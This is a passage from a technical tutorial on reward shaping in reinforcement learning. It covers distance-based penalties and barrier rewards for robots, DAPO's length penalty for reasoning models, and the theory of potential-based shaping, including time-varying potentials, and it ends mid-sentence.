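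All of these measures require the designer to know where the hazards are. In *Safety Distance*, Giammona and Neuberg suggest measuring the agent's distance from any place where the environment changes sharply, such as a sudden drop or a jump in temperature, because such places are often dangerous. This could work for hazards the agent has never encountered. They showed the measure only with a robot that moved at random, so it is still unclear whether it would help one that learns.

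### Shape

The table gives four common penalty shapes, each with a weight of 1. The radius r is 3, and the exponential shrinks by a factor of e over each unit of distance (ℓ = 1).

| Shape | f(d) | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ramp | 1 − d/r | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−d/ℓ) | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Inverse distance (Khatib) | ½(1/d − 1/r)² | 46.7 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0 |
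| Logarithmic barrier | ln(r/d) | 3.40 | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0 |

The shape of the slope can decide which route is optimal. In the two-route example, suppose A and B are one cell from the pit, while C and five cells on the long route are two cells away. With a linear ramp of weight w, the short route loses 1.60w on average and the long route loses 1.67w, because the long route is less dangerous but has more steps inside the slope. With P = 10, no weight will make the robot choose the long route. With P = 30, the robot chooses the long route when there is no slope, but a ramp with a weight above about 11 makes it take the short route past the pit again.

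The other three shapes avoid this because they fall faster between one cell and two. With P = 10, the long route becomes optimal at a weight of about 7.5 for the exponential (if the designer cuts it off at three cells), 3.2 for the inverse distance and 2.5 for the logarithmic barrier. In this layout, the penalty at one cell has to be at least 2.1 times the penalty at two cells. The linear ramp would also work with a radius of 2, because it would then not reach the long route.

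The linear ramp's other advantages are that it has a maximum, is exactly zero outside the radius, and grows by the same amount with each step closer, so the designer can easily see what a given weight will do. Jeon, Heim and colleagues used ramps in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* to keep a simulated running robot away from its physical limits, with the ramps starting at 80% of the maximum torque and 90% of the joint limits. The exponential has no corner at the edge, but it never reaches zero, so it slightly penalizes every state unless the designer cuts it off.

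Inverse-distance and logarithmic barrier penalties are small far from the undesired state and grow without bound near it, so in principle they can outweigh any task reward. However, an agent that moves in discrete steps may jump from where the penalty is small straight into the undesired state. Very large penalties can also destabilize training, so designers usually cap or modify these functions.

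The weight sets how much closeness to the undesired state matters relative to the rest of the reward. For the two-route robot, a c of 0.63 makes the total penalty for a step beside the pit 1.63 times that for an ordinary step. Jeon and colleagues found that results were much more sensitive to the weights of direct shaping rewards than to those of potential-based ones.

### When a direct penalty is harmless

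A direct penalty changes the optimal policy only if it falls on states that the policy could otherwise visit. If the penalty is never positive, and is zero in every state that some optimal policy π\* could visit from the start, then π\* is still optimal after the designer adds the penalty.

To prove this, let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J′(π) its expected return with the penalty included. For every policy π,

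J′(π) ≤ J(π) ≤ J(π\*) = J′(π\*)

The first inequality holds because the penalty can only lower a return. The second holds because π\* is optimal for the true reward. The final equality holds because π\* never incurs the penalty. So no policy does better than π\* with the penalty in place. For any policy that does equally well, both inequalities must be equalities, so that policy was also optimal without the penalty. The penalty can therefore break ties among optimal policies, but it can't make a suboptimal policy optimal.

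With P = 30, the long route is optimal and avoids A and B, so a penalty of any size on those two cells leaves it optimal. With P = 10, the only optimal route goes through A and B, so a penalty there can change which route is optimal. The wide linear ramp did harm at P = 30 because it also covered part of the long route.

To meet the condition, the designer only needs to know some region that a good policy never has to enter, which is often easier than knowing the policy itself. But the guarantee holds only from the start state. If a gust of wind pushed the robot into the penalized region, the penalty might make it leave by a worse route than it would have chosen without the penalty.

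In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) used a penalty of this kind to teach robots to pass each other on the right. Two robots that meet head-on can pass on either side equally quickly, so the researchers gave each robot a fixed penalty whenever another one approached on the wrong side. Training took 700 episodes, but 1,250 when they made the penalized regions 30% smaller. Larger regions could make training unstable. As long as training succeeded, the size of the regions made little difference to the final behavior. The researchers attributed this to the desired behavior lying outside the regions.

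### Robots among pedestrians

Research on robots that move through crowds provides a well-documented series of penalty slopes, starting with *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2016). The robot received 1 for reaching its goal, −0.25 for a collision, and a smaller penalty for coming within 0.2 metres of another agent. That distance was the smallest gap predicted for the next second if both kept their velocities, so it took speed into account.

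The penalty in the paper is −0.1 − d/2, where d is the distance to the other agent, so it wrongly grows as the robot moves away. The robot loses 0.1 when almost touching the other agent and nearly 0.2 when just inside the 0.2 metre limit, so once inside it can reduce its penalty by moving closer. A different team, Chen, Liu and colleagues, wrote in *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018) that they were following the earlier formula, but printed it as −0.1 + d/2, which correctly shrinks the penalty to zero at the limit. The original minus sign may therefore be a misprint, though *Reward Shaping with Subgoals for Social Navigation* (2021) repeated it.

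Other researchers changed the slope. *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2018) used a reward of −0.1 + 0.05d, which rises with d, as it should, but is almost flat and jumps to zero at 0.2 metres. *Multi-agent Motion Planning for Dense and Dynamic Environments via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseini Semnani, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used a much steeper reward, 10d − 1, below 0.1 metres and raised the collision penalty to 1.

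| Reward | Collision | d = 0.01 m | d = 0.05 m | d = 0.1 m | d = 0.15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2016 | −0.25 | −0.105 | −0.125 | −0.150 | −0.175 |
| Everett and colleagues, 2018 | −0.25 | −0.0995 | −0.0975 | −0.095 | −0.0925 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2018 | −0.25 | −0.095 | −0.075 | −0.050 | −0.025 |
| Hosseini Semnani and colleagues, 2020 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The results of the 2016 paper don't show which sign its code used, because either sign penalizes every gap below 0.2 metres and none above it. Early in training, the agents in a test case stayed more than 0.4 metres apart. By the end they passed at about 0.2 metres, and in random tests with two agents the average closest distance was 0.199 metres. In effect, the radius of the penalty set the distance they kept. They also reached their goals sooner than agents using ORCA, a standard geometric method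 for choosing collision-free velocities. With eight agents, their average delay relative to an unobstructed straight path was 0.54 seconds, against 0.96 for ORCA.

The 2018 crowd experiments suggest that the slope did more for comfort than for preventing collisions. In 500 test cases with people who reacted to the robot, the best policy had no collisions and spent 3% of its time within 0.2 metres of someone. In another 500, the people could not see the robot, and the researchers removed the penalty for closeness. The same design also had no collisions there. The comparison doesn't isolate the slope's effect, because the people also behaved differently. The researchers also did not report how close the robot came to people in the second setting.

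With the steeper slope, groups of sixteen robots collided less often but got stuck more often. Hosseini Semnani and colleagues tested groups of robots in an area of 8 by 8 metres, with 50 cases for each group size. With eight robots, the failure rate fell from 20% with the reward of Everett and colleagues to 4% with the new one. With sixteen, the overall failure rate was similar, at 82% with the old reward and 84% with the new one, but collisions fell from 74% of cases to 4%, while cases with a stuck robot rose from 8% to 80%. The researchers thought the higher collision penalty had made the robots too cautious. They had also added a reward for progress towards the goal and changed the training procedure, so the slope may not explain the whole difference. Their final system switched to a planner based on repulsive forces whenever a robot was stuck, too close to another or on its own, which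 reduced failures with sixteen robots to 38%.

### Barrier rewards for legged robots

Recent work on walking robots uses barriers to keep quantities such as joint speed within limits. The plain logarithmic barrier is hard to use here because it is infinite at the limit and undefined beyond it, and an untrained robot constantly exceeds its limits. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) notes that barrier methods tend to be overly conservative, so they suit applications where safety matters most.

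Kim, Lee and Park (2024), in *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards*, replaced the part of the barrier near the limit with a parabola. If z is the remaining distance to the limit, negative when the robot has exceeded it, the reward is 0.1 times

B(z) = ln z if z > δ, and ln δ − ½[((z − 2δ)/δ)² − 1] if z ≤ δ

The parabola takes over at a distance δ before the limit and continues beyond it, so the reward is always finite. A smaller δ makes the parabola steeper. For example, the robot's joints had a speed limit of 8 radians per second in either direction, with δ = 2. When the barriers for both directions are added together, the reward for each joint is 0.42 at rest, 0.33 at a speed of 6, 0.20 at the limit and −0.38 at 12.

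These rewards do not meet the condition for harmlessness, because they vary everywhere inside the limits and pull the robot towards the middle of the range. The researchers intended this, to guide the robot's style of movement. Their 45 kg four-legged robot learned to gallop at 4.67 metres per second and to run on two legs at 3.6 metres per second. Halving or doubling δ did not noticeably affect how well it followed speed commands in 2,000 simulated environments. The researchers estimated the value of the barrier rewards separately from that of the other rewards, partly to stop the robot from ending episodes early to escape the sharp penalties. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) uses the same kind of barrier and separate value estimates for a one-legged robot that does flips.

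In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) designed a barrier with a maximum. It starts at 70% of a limit and equals 1 − (1 − u)^κ, where u rises from 0 at that point to 1 at the limit, and κ = 2 in their main experiments. They used the barrier to set the probability that the episode ends on each step, rather than subtracting it from the reward. When the episode ends, the robot loses all its later rewards, which is a punishment only if it can expect positive rewards from continuing. For an arm joint with a limit of 1.5 radians per second, the probability is zero up to 1.05, reaches 37.5% per step at 1.275, and approaches 50% at the limit. Beyond the limit it rises further, up to 100%.

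This barrier is steepest where it begins and flat at the limit, whereas a logarithmic barrier gets steeper toward the limit. The robot therefore has a strong incentive to stay below 70% of the limit, but little reason to prefer 95% to 99%. In simulation, the barrier halved the average speed of the arm joints, from 0.32 to 0.16 radians per second. The abruptness of the arm commands fell from 0.83 without the barrier to 0.65 with it, a difference within the variation between runs. A robot trained with ordinary smoothness rewards scored 1.72 on this measure, so most of the improvement over that robot came from other parts of the method.

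Barriers used in this way discourage violations but do not rule them out. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that agents can still break the limits, particularly early in training or in unfamiliar conditions. It also calls the choice of weight brittle, because a low weight fails to prevent violations and a high one makes the agent too cautious.

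### A length limit for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve problems through long chains of reasoning. The training software cuts off any answer that reaches a maximum length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Being cut off is an undesired state, and developers usually penalize every cut-off answer by the same amount.

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces this with a ramp called the soft overlong punishment. If L is the length of the answer, L_max is the maximum and L_cache is the width of the ramp, the length penalty is

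- 0 if L ≤ L_max − L_cache
- (L_max − L_cache − L)/L_cache if L is between L_max − L_cache and L_max
- −1 if L > L_max

The developers set the maximum length at 20,480 tokens and the ramp's width at 4,096, so the ramp begins at 16,384. They add the penalty to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other.

| Length in tokens | Length penalty | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
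| 16,384 or less | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A correct answer always scores more than a wrong one, however long it is, but the length penalty can still discourage useful reasoning. Going from 16,384 to 18,432 tokens lowers the reward by 0.5, and a correct answer earns 2 more than a wrong one, so the extra length is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 25 percentage points. The penalty is harmless if the model can do its best work within 16,384 tokens. Unlike the robots' penalties, this one applies only once per answer, so it doesn't build up with every token past 16,384.

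The developers trained a model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The basic algorithm scored 30%, and they then added their changes one at a time. Ignoring answers that had been cut off, instead of penalizing them, raised the score to 36%. The developers argue that a flat penalty adds noise because it punishes sound reasoning merely for being long. A change that encourages exploration raised the score to 38%, the ramp raised it to 41%, and two more changes raised it to 50%.

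So removing the flat penalty helped twice as much as adding the ramp, and the ramp's three-point gain is uncertain. The developers averaged each score over 32 repetitions of the test, which reduces noise in the testing but not variation between training runs. The gain might also have been different if they had added the changes in another order.

Only some later projects have kept the ramp. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes it as part of the algorithm and applies the penalty to its own reward. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce much longer outputs, lists the ramp among DAPO's changes but names only three others that it adopts.

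## Adding the slope without changing the optimal policy

A direct penalty is sure to be harmless only if it falls on states that some optimal policy never visits, and a designer often cannot tell which states those are. The designer doesn't need to know this to use potential-based shaping, which adds F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a policy is optimal with this addition exactly when it is optimal without it, whatever the environment and the true reward, so the designer can place the slope even across the best route. According to *Reward shaping*, Porteus had published a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

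The theorem requires either that the discount factor is below 1 and the potential is bounded, or that every episode ends and the potential is zero in every terminal state. A designer who uses an inverse-distance or logarithmic slope as the potential should therefore cap it.

### Why the optimal policy stays the same

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Its discounted shaping rewards are

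[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first term cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. Only the two ends of the sum remain:

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. If the episode ends at s_N, it is zero because the terminal potential is zero. In both cases the shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control where it starts, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the best policy is still the best. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force field such as gravity, where the energy needed to move an object depends only on where it starts and ends.

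The same argument works from any state, so the shaping lowers every Q-value at a state s by Φ(s). Klassen derives this from the Bellman equation, which the optimal Q-values satisfy:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the expectation and take it away again inside the maximum:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q, so Q − Φ gives the optimal Q-values of the shaped problem. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action at s, subtracting it doesn't change which action has the highest value.

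The shift by Φ(s) also applies to the values of suboptimal policies, so if a policy's expected return is 0.5 below the best possible with shaping, it is also 0.5 below without it. This is useful because training usually stops before the policy is optimal.

### A dip around the pit

In the two-route example with P = 10, let Φ be −10 at A and B and 0 everywhere else, including the pit and the goal. The robot now loses 10 when it moves next to the pit, and gets 10 back when it moves on to C or falls in.

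| Step | Q-value without shaping | Q-value with the dip |
|---|---|---|
| Start, towards A | 13.2225 | 13.2225 |
| Start, along the long route | 12 | 12 |
| From A | 14.2225 | 24.2225 |
| From B | 16.55 | 26.55 |
| From C | 19 | 19 |

The values at A and B are 10 higher because a robot there has already lost 10 and has yet to regain it. At the start, where the robot chooses its route, the values of the two routes are unchanged, and they would be even if the dip were 1,000.

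With discounting, the shaping rewards after an agent approaches a hazard must make up for any delay in leaving. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an agent moves from a state where Φ is 0 to one beside a hazard where Φ is −10. The move gives 0.99 × (−10) − 0 = −9.9. Each further step beside the hazard gives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1, and returning to a state where Φ is 0 gives 10. Discounted to the time of entry, leaving on the next step is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. If the agent stays for ten more steps first, those steps are worth about 0.95 in total and the reward for leaving is worth about 8.95. If it never leaves, the rewards of 0.1 add up to 0.1 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99), which is again 9.9. The later rewards therefore cancel the penalty for approaching, however long the agent stays.

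A dip in the potential can therefore help an agent learn sooner that the true reward makes a state bad, as in the two-route example when P is 30, but it cannot make a state worth avoiding if the true reward does not.

*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of a cart that has to balance a pole and is penalized only for crashing. If the potential is minus the pole's angle from upright, the agent soon gets evidence that tipping over is bad, and the optimal policy doesn't change. A designer who also disliked a leaning pole for its own sake would have to add a penalty for leaning to the true reward.

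### Where the episode ends

The proof assumes that the leftover term γ^N Φ(s_N) is zero or approaches zero. If an episode ends in a terminal state with nonzero potential, the term stays in the return. The agent's actions affect where the episode ends, so the term can change which policy is best.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows this with an agent that can end the episode in either of two states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Starting from a potential of 0, the agent receives 1,000γ for reaching the first and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

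The same mistake is easy to make with an undesired state, because the pit seems the natural place for the lowest potential. Suppose Φ is −20 in the pit and −10 at A and B. Without discounting, the shaping rewards add up to −20 on a trip that ends in the pit and 0 on a trip that ends at the goal. This has the same effect as raising P from 10 to 30, which makes the long route optimal. Any pit potential below about −12.5 changes the best route, because it raises the effective penalty above the threshold of 22.5. If the designer wants a larger penalty, it is clearer to put it in the true reward.

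Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but found that this does not solve the problem. In the two-route example, a robot that fell would never get its 10 back, so it would lose 20 from a fall instead of 10. The best route would change again if the dip were deeper than about 12.5. His solution is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the episode stops.

This includes states where the episode stops only because time has run out. If a robot is at A when that happens, it should get its 10 back. Otherwise the shaping penalizes it for ending the episode at A, which the true reward does not do. If the episode continues past A, A keeps its usual potential.

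### Other changes to the reward

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. As the course notes *Inverse RL* state it, if F is not a potential difference, then there is some environment and some true reward for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. A shaping reward that is not a potential difference may therefore still leave the optimal policy unchanged in the designer's own environment.

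In the two-route example, suppose the direct penalty is 1 for each step from A or B, which lowers the short route's average return by 1.95. This changes the best route if P is between about 2.5 and 22.5. If P is smaller, the short route is still better, and if P is larger, the long route was already better without the penalty. A designer who knows P can check whether the direct penalty changes the best route, but one who knows nothing about P, the slip probability or the route lengths can be sure only that a potential difference won't change it.

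The original proof of the converse assumes that any state might lead to any other, but designers usually know that some moves are impossible. In a grid, for example, a designer may not know where the walls are but still know that a robot cannot jump between distant cells. Jenner and colleagues proved that even with such knowledge, potential differences are the only shaping rewards that preserve the optimal policies in every environment consistent with that knowledge. Their proof requires that wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them.

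The same paper gives a test for recognising a potential difference without knowing Φ. The test compares the total discounted shaping reward on two two-step paths with the same start and end. A potential difference gives the same total, γ²Φ(end) − Φ(start), on both paths. A direct penalty of 1 for stepping from a cell beside the hazard fails the test, because it gives −γ on a path through that cell and 0 on a path around it. If any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves that lead to a common state, a shaping reward that passes the test for every such pair of paths must be a potential difference.

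More is possible when the designer knows the environment completely. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies of one given environment. A new reward R₂ qualifies if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

E[R₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality for the actions that were optimal under the old reward and for no others. Ψ then gives the optimal values under the new reward. Potential differences always qualify, but so do many other changes, because the inequality lets the designer make a bad action worse by any amount. A direct penalty at A and B when P is 30 is one example. The drawback is that the designer has to know which actions are optimal, and a designer who knows that hardly needs to train the agent.

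A change that requires less knowledge is to move reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Skalse and colleagues show that this leaves all Q-values unchanged. For example, the designer can replace the penalty for a fall with an equivalent penalty on each step from A or B without knowing the best route.

Fewer reward changes preserve the policy of an agent that acts partly at random, such as one trained to maximize entropy as well as reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that only potential shaping, the averaging just described, and combinations of the two do so. Because potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged, the slope cannot make such an agent's final policy any safer. For example, the two-route robot with P = 50 and a temperature of 1 still takes the dangerous route on about 6% of trips after a dip is added to the potential.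 A direct penalty of 1 per step at A and B lowers the share to about 1%, although the long route was already optimal.

### Potentials as starting estimates

Since a potential difference does not change the optimal policy, its benefit must come from how it affects learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) identified this effect by comparing two Q-learning agents, one that receives shaping rewards from a potential Φ and one that receives none but starts with its estimate for every action in a state s raised by Φ(s).

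Wiewiora proved that if both agents have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amount at every step. Suppose this has been true so far. When the agents move from s to s′, the shaped agent adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The other agent's estimates already contain Φ(s′) for the next state and Φ(s) for the current one, so its update includes the same term and the two updates are equal. The agents' estimates therefore differ only by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Most ways of choosing an action, including taking the best action with occasional random ones, depend only on the differences between the estimates for a state's actions, so the two agents also behave alike.

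The dip at the pit is therefore equivalent to starting the robot's estimates for A and B at −10 before its first trip. Sutton and Barto advise putting a designer's hints into the starting estimates rather than the reward, but the two methods are equivalent here. Wiewiora recommends setting the starting estimates directly when the agent keeps them in a table, because it is simpler. Shaping is still useful with a neural network, where setting the initial output for each state is difficult.

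The equivalence also implies that the ideal potential Φ(s) is the optimal value of s, because the agent then starts with the correct state values. Klassen notes that all optimal values in the shaped problem are then zero. With P = 30, the optimal values in the two-route example are about 12.3 at A, 15.6 at B and 19 at C. Without the pit, they would be 17, 18 and 19. The ideal dip is therefore about 4.7 deep at A and 2.5 deep at B. It is deeper at A because a robot there still has to get past B.

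Designers do not know these values and have to approximate them. In one test, Ng, Harada and Russell used a grid where each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. They roughly estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. The natural extension would be to lower the potential around hazards by a plausible amount.

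A dip that is much too deep can slow learning even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Wiewiora points out that when the starting estimates are too low, an agent may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In deterministic environments, starting estimates that are too high keep this time polynomial. If the only way to the goal leads past a hazard, a deep dip lowers the agent's starting estimates for the states it needs to explore. As Parr says, a bad potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same.

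### Shifting the potential

Adding the same number to every potential does not change which states look better than others, but it can decide whether the agent learns quickly. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this by looking at the first update. If all estimates start at Q₀ and the true reward for an ordinary step is r, the estimate for an action rises if

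r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

and falls if the left side is smaller. An action whose estimate rises looks better than the actions the agent has not tried, so the agent repeats it. A warning works from the start only if it pushes the left side below the right.

Müller and Kudenko tested how much this matters on a 25-by-25 grid, using the optimal values as the potential, which should give the best possible guidance. Agents whose estimates started at −1 or 1 did not learn to reach the goal efficiently within 100,000 steps. Agents whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, and those that started 0.01 away from 0 settled even sooner.

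To correct a mismatch, they add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, where the bias b is (1 − γ)Q₀ − r. This adds b to the reward for every step between non-terminal states. Terminal states keep their potential of zero, so the shift also changes the reward for ending the episode. For γ = 0.99, the table shows a dip of 10 around a hazard before and after the designer raises every non-terminal potential by 10 (b = −0.1).

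| Move | Φ = 0 away from the hazard, −10 beside it | Φ = 10 away from the hazard, 0 beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Between two safe states | 0 | −0.1 |
| Next to the hazard | −9.9 | −10 |
| Along the hazard | +0.1 | 0 |
| Away from the hazard | +10 | +9.9 |
| Into the hazard, ending the episode | +10 | 0 |
| To the goal from a safe state | 0 | −10 |

Both versions have the same optimal policy. The higher potential no longer rewards the agent for falling or for lingering beside the hazard, but it subtracts 10 from the agent's reward for reaching the goal. Early in training, the agent may therefore avoid the goal until its value estimates become more accurate.

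The bias formula can make the problem at terminal states much worse. In a task with γ = 0.99, a reward of −1 per step and estimates that start at zero, b is 1, and the formula lowers every non-terminal potential by 100. Ending the episode in any way, including by falling into the pit, then adds an extra 100 to the reward. With P = 10 and the dip of 10, a first fall would give a reward of 99. The robot would eventually learn that other routes are better, but at first the shaping would draw it into the pit.

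Müller and Kudenko acknowledge this weakness, and it appeared in their experiments. On a grid with a reward only at the goal, the correct bias was small. Only agents with that bias found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps, and they found it quickly. When each step had a reward of −1, the correct bias still worked best, but the results varied a lot between runs. The shift made the final state of every episode attractive, even when the episode ended because time ran out. Some agents kept returning to one of these time-out states and never learned to reach the goal.

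They then trained neural networks on two standard control tasks, with ten runs for each bias. One task was balancing a pole on a cart, with a reward of 1 per step and a potential that fell as the pole leaned. Agents with a bias of zero or below learned faster than agents without shaping and reached a better policy. Agents with a positive bias hardly learned to balance. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since with γ = 0.99 a bias of 1 adds 100 to the reward for letting the pole fall, while a bias of −1 subtracts 100. In the other task, a car had to build up speed in a valley to climb out of it, with a reward of −1 per step. Only agents with a bias of 0 or 1 solved it reliably, and those with a bias of 1 reached the best policies, as expected from the formula.

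When the undesired state ends the episode, these results favor potentials that are positive in ordinary states, so that the agent loses potential when it fails. The agent also loses potential when it reaches a goal, so this choice suits tasks with no goal state, like balancing, better than tasks like the robot's.

### Slopes made of small steps

A smooth potential creates another problem, because discounting can outweigh a small change in Φ. With a negative potential, a step towards the hazard that lowers Φ by δ still earns a positive shaping reward if

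δ < (1 − γ)|Φ|/γ

where Φ is the potential before the step. (Müller and Kudenko print this inequality the wrong way round, but it follows from their own derivation.)

Robots often take steps this small. A robot that makes 100 decisions per second while moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 5 millimetres per decision. Suppose its potential falls by 10 for each metre it moves towards a ledge, and is currently −10. With γ = 0.99, a step towards the ledge earns a shaping reward of about 0.05, standing still earns 0.1 and a step away earns about 0.15. These rewards rank the actions correctly, so a robot that has tried all three will prefer to step away. But if its estimates start at zero and the true reward is zero, a first step towards the ledge raises the estimate for that action, and the robot will tend to repeat it.

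With a positive potential, a step that lowers Φ always has a negative shaping reward. The error is instead that a small increase in Φ can also have a negative reward. To limit this, Müller and Kudenko use an exponential potential, which replaces Φ with 32^Φ. The smallest increase in Φ that gives a positive reward is then the same everywhere, about 0.003 when γ = 0.99 and Φ runs from 0 to 1. With the original potential, it would grow in proportion to Φ, up to about 0.01.

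### A running robot

Most tests of potential-based shaping have used grids and other small problems. Jeon and colleagues tried it on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run at a commanded speed by controlling ten leg joints. They added three shaping rewards, for keeping the body upright, holding it at a height of 0.6 metres, and keeping the legs symmetrical and pointing forwards. They trained ten robots with these rewards added directly, ten with the same functions used as potentials, and ten with no shaping.

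The potentials sped up learning less than studies of small problems had suggested. The robots trained with them learned slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher return on the unshaped reward, but the researchers call the gain marginal. The potentials also made the results more consistent. The variance of the final return was 0.95 with potentials, 1.91 with direct rewards and 2.03 without shaping. Both kinds of shaping also corrected the odd gait of the unshaped robots, which ran with their legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns.

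The main benefit was the lower sensitivity to weights already mentioned, which the researchers tested by varying each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With large direct rewards, the robots gave up performance on the task to satisfy the shaping. A large reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The robots' average height while running shows the same effect on a smaller scale. It was 0.596 metres with a direct reward, almost exactly the height the designers had specified, and 0.639 metres with a potential.

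These robots did not have the full guarantee of policy invariance. Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable with the correct discount factor in the shaping reward, so they used Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), while the agent still discounted its rewards by 0.99. This adds 0.01 × Φ(next state) to the correct shaping reward on every step. For a dip of 10 around a hazard, the added term is a direct penalty of 0.1 for each step that ends beside the hazard. Leaving out the discount factor therefore removes the reward for lingering beside the hazard, but adds a weak direct penalty that can change the optimal policy when two routes are nearly equal.

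## Potentials that change during training or depend on actions

A potential that gives each state a fixed value suits a fixed hazard such as a pit. But hazards such as people and vehicles move, and a designer's estimate of where danger lies may improve while the agent trains. Some dangers also lie in actions rather than states. For example, a car on ice is in the same state whether the driver is about to brake gently or hard.

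Researchers have extended potential-based shaping to potentials that change during training or depend on actions. These extensions preserve the optimal policy only under certain conditions, and one well-known method turned out not to preserve it at all.

### Potentials that change over time

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, added time to the potential:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

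Here t is the time when the agent arrived in state s, and t′ is the time when it arrived in the next state s′. The potentials still cancel, which preserves the optimal policy, as long as each state's potential stays the same from when the agent arrives until it leaves. The potential must still be zero when the episode ends.

The guarantee fails if the designer's program looks up both potentials at the time of the move. Suppose there is no discounting and a robot waits in a cell with a potential of 0. An approaching hazard lowers the cell's potential to −10, and the robot then moves to a cell with a potential of 0. Under the correct formula, the robot loses 10 when the hazard approaches and gets 10 back when it leaves. If the program uses only current potentials, the robot gains 10 by leaving but loses nothing when the hazard approaches. It can earn reward indefinitely by letting hazards come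 close and then moving away.

If the agent can observe a moving hazard's position, that position is part of the state, and the potential can be a fixed function of the distance between the agent and the hazard rather than one that changes over time.

Devlin and Kudenko tested their formula in a maze where the shortest route took 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a cell, the program gave that cell a new random potential. In one version the potential was between 0 and 50. In the other it was between 0 and the cell's distance to the goal, which on average rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. Agents learned the 41-step route in both versions, though more slowly than without shaping. The test is easier than it sounds because the range of potentials for each cell never changed. In the first version, every cell's potential averages 25 over many visits, so the shaping amounts to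 noise.

The guarantee is weaker with several agents. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, but it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In a game for two agents, one branch always gave a reward of 5, and the other gave 10 if the agents chose the same action and −10 if they did not. Devlin and Kudenko gave the −10 state a potential of 35 to 50 and every other state 0 to 15, so the shaping drew the agents towards the worst outcome. They still never settled on it, and they learned to get the reward of 10 more often than unshaped agents, which got it less than 10% of the time.

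Many current algorithms store past moves in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, which creates another way for the cancellation to fail. Suppose the buffer holds a move into cell A recorded when A's potential was 0, and a move out of A recorded after the designer lowered that potential to −10. The stored shaping rewards are 0 for entering and 10 for leaving, so passing through A appears to earn 10. The designer can avoid this by recomputing all the stored shaping rewards whenever the potential changes, but the agent's value estimates then have to adjust to each new version. According to Bahrpeyma, it is still an open question how fast a shaping reward can change without destabilizing the learner.

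### Potentials that depend on actions

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on the action as well as the state:

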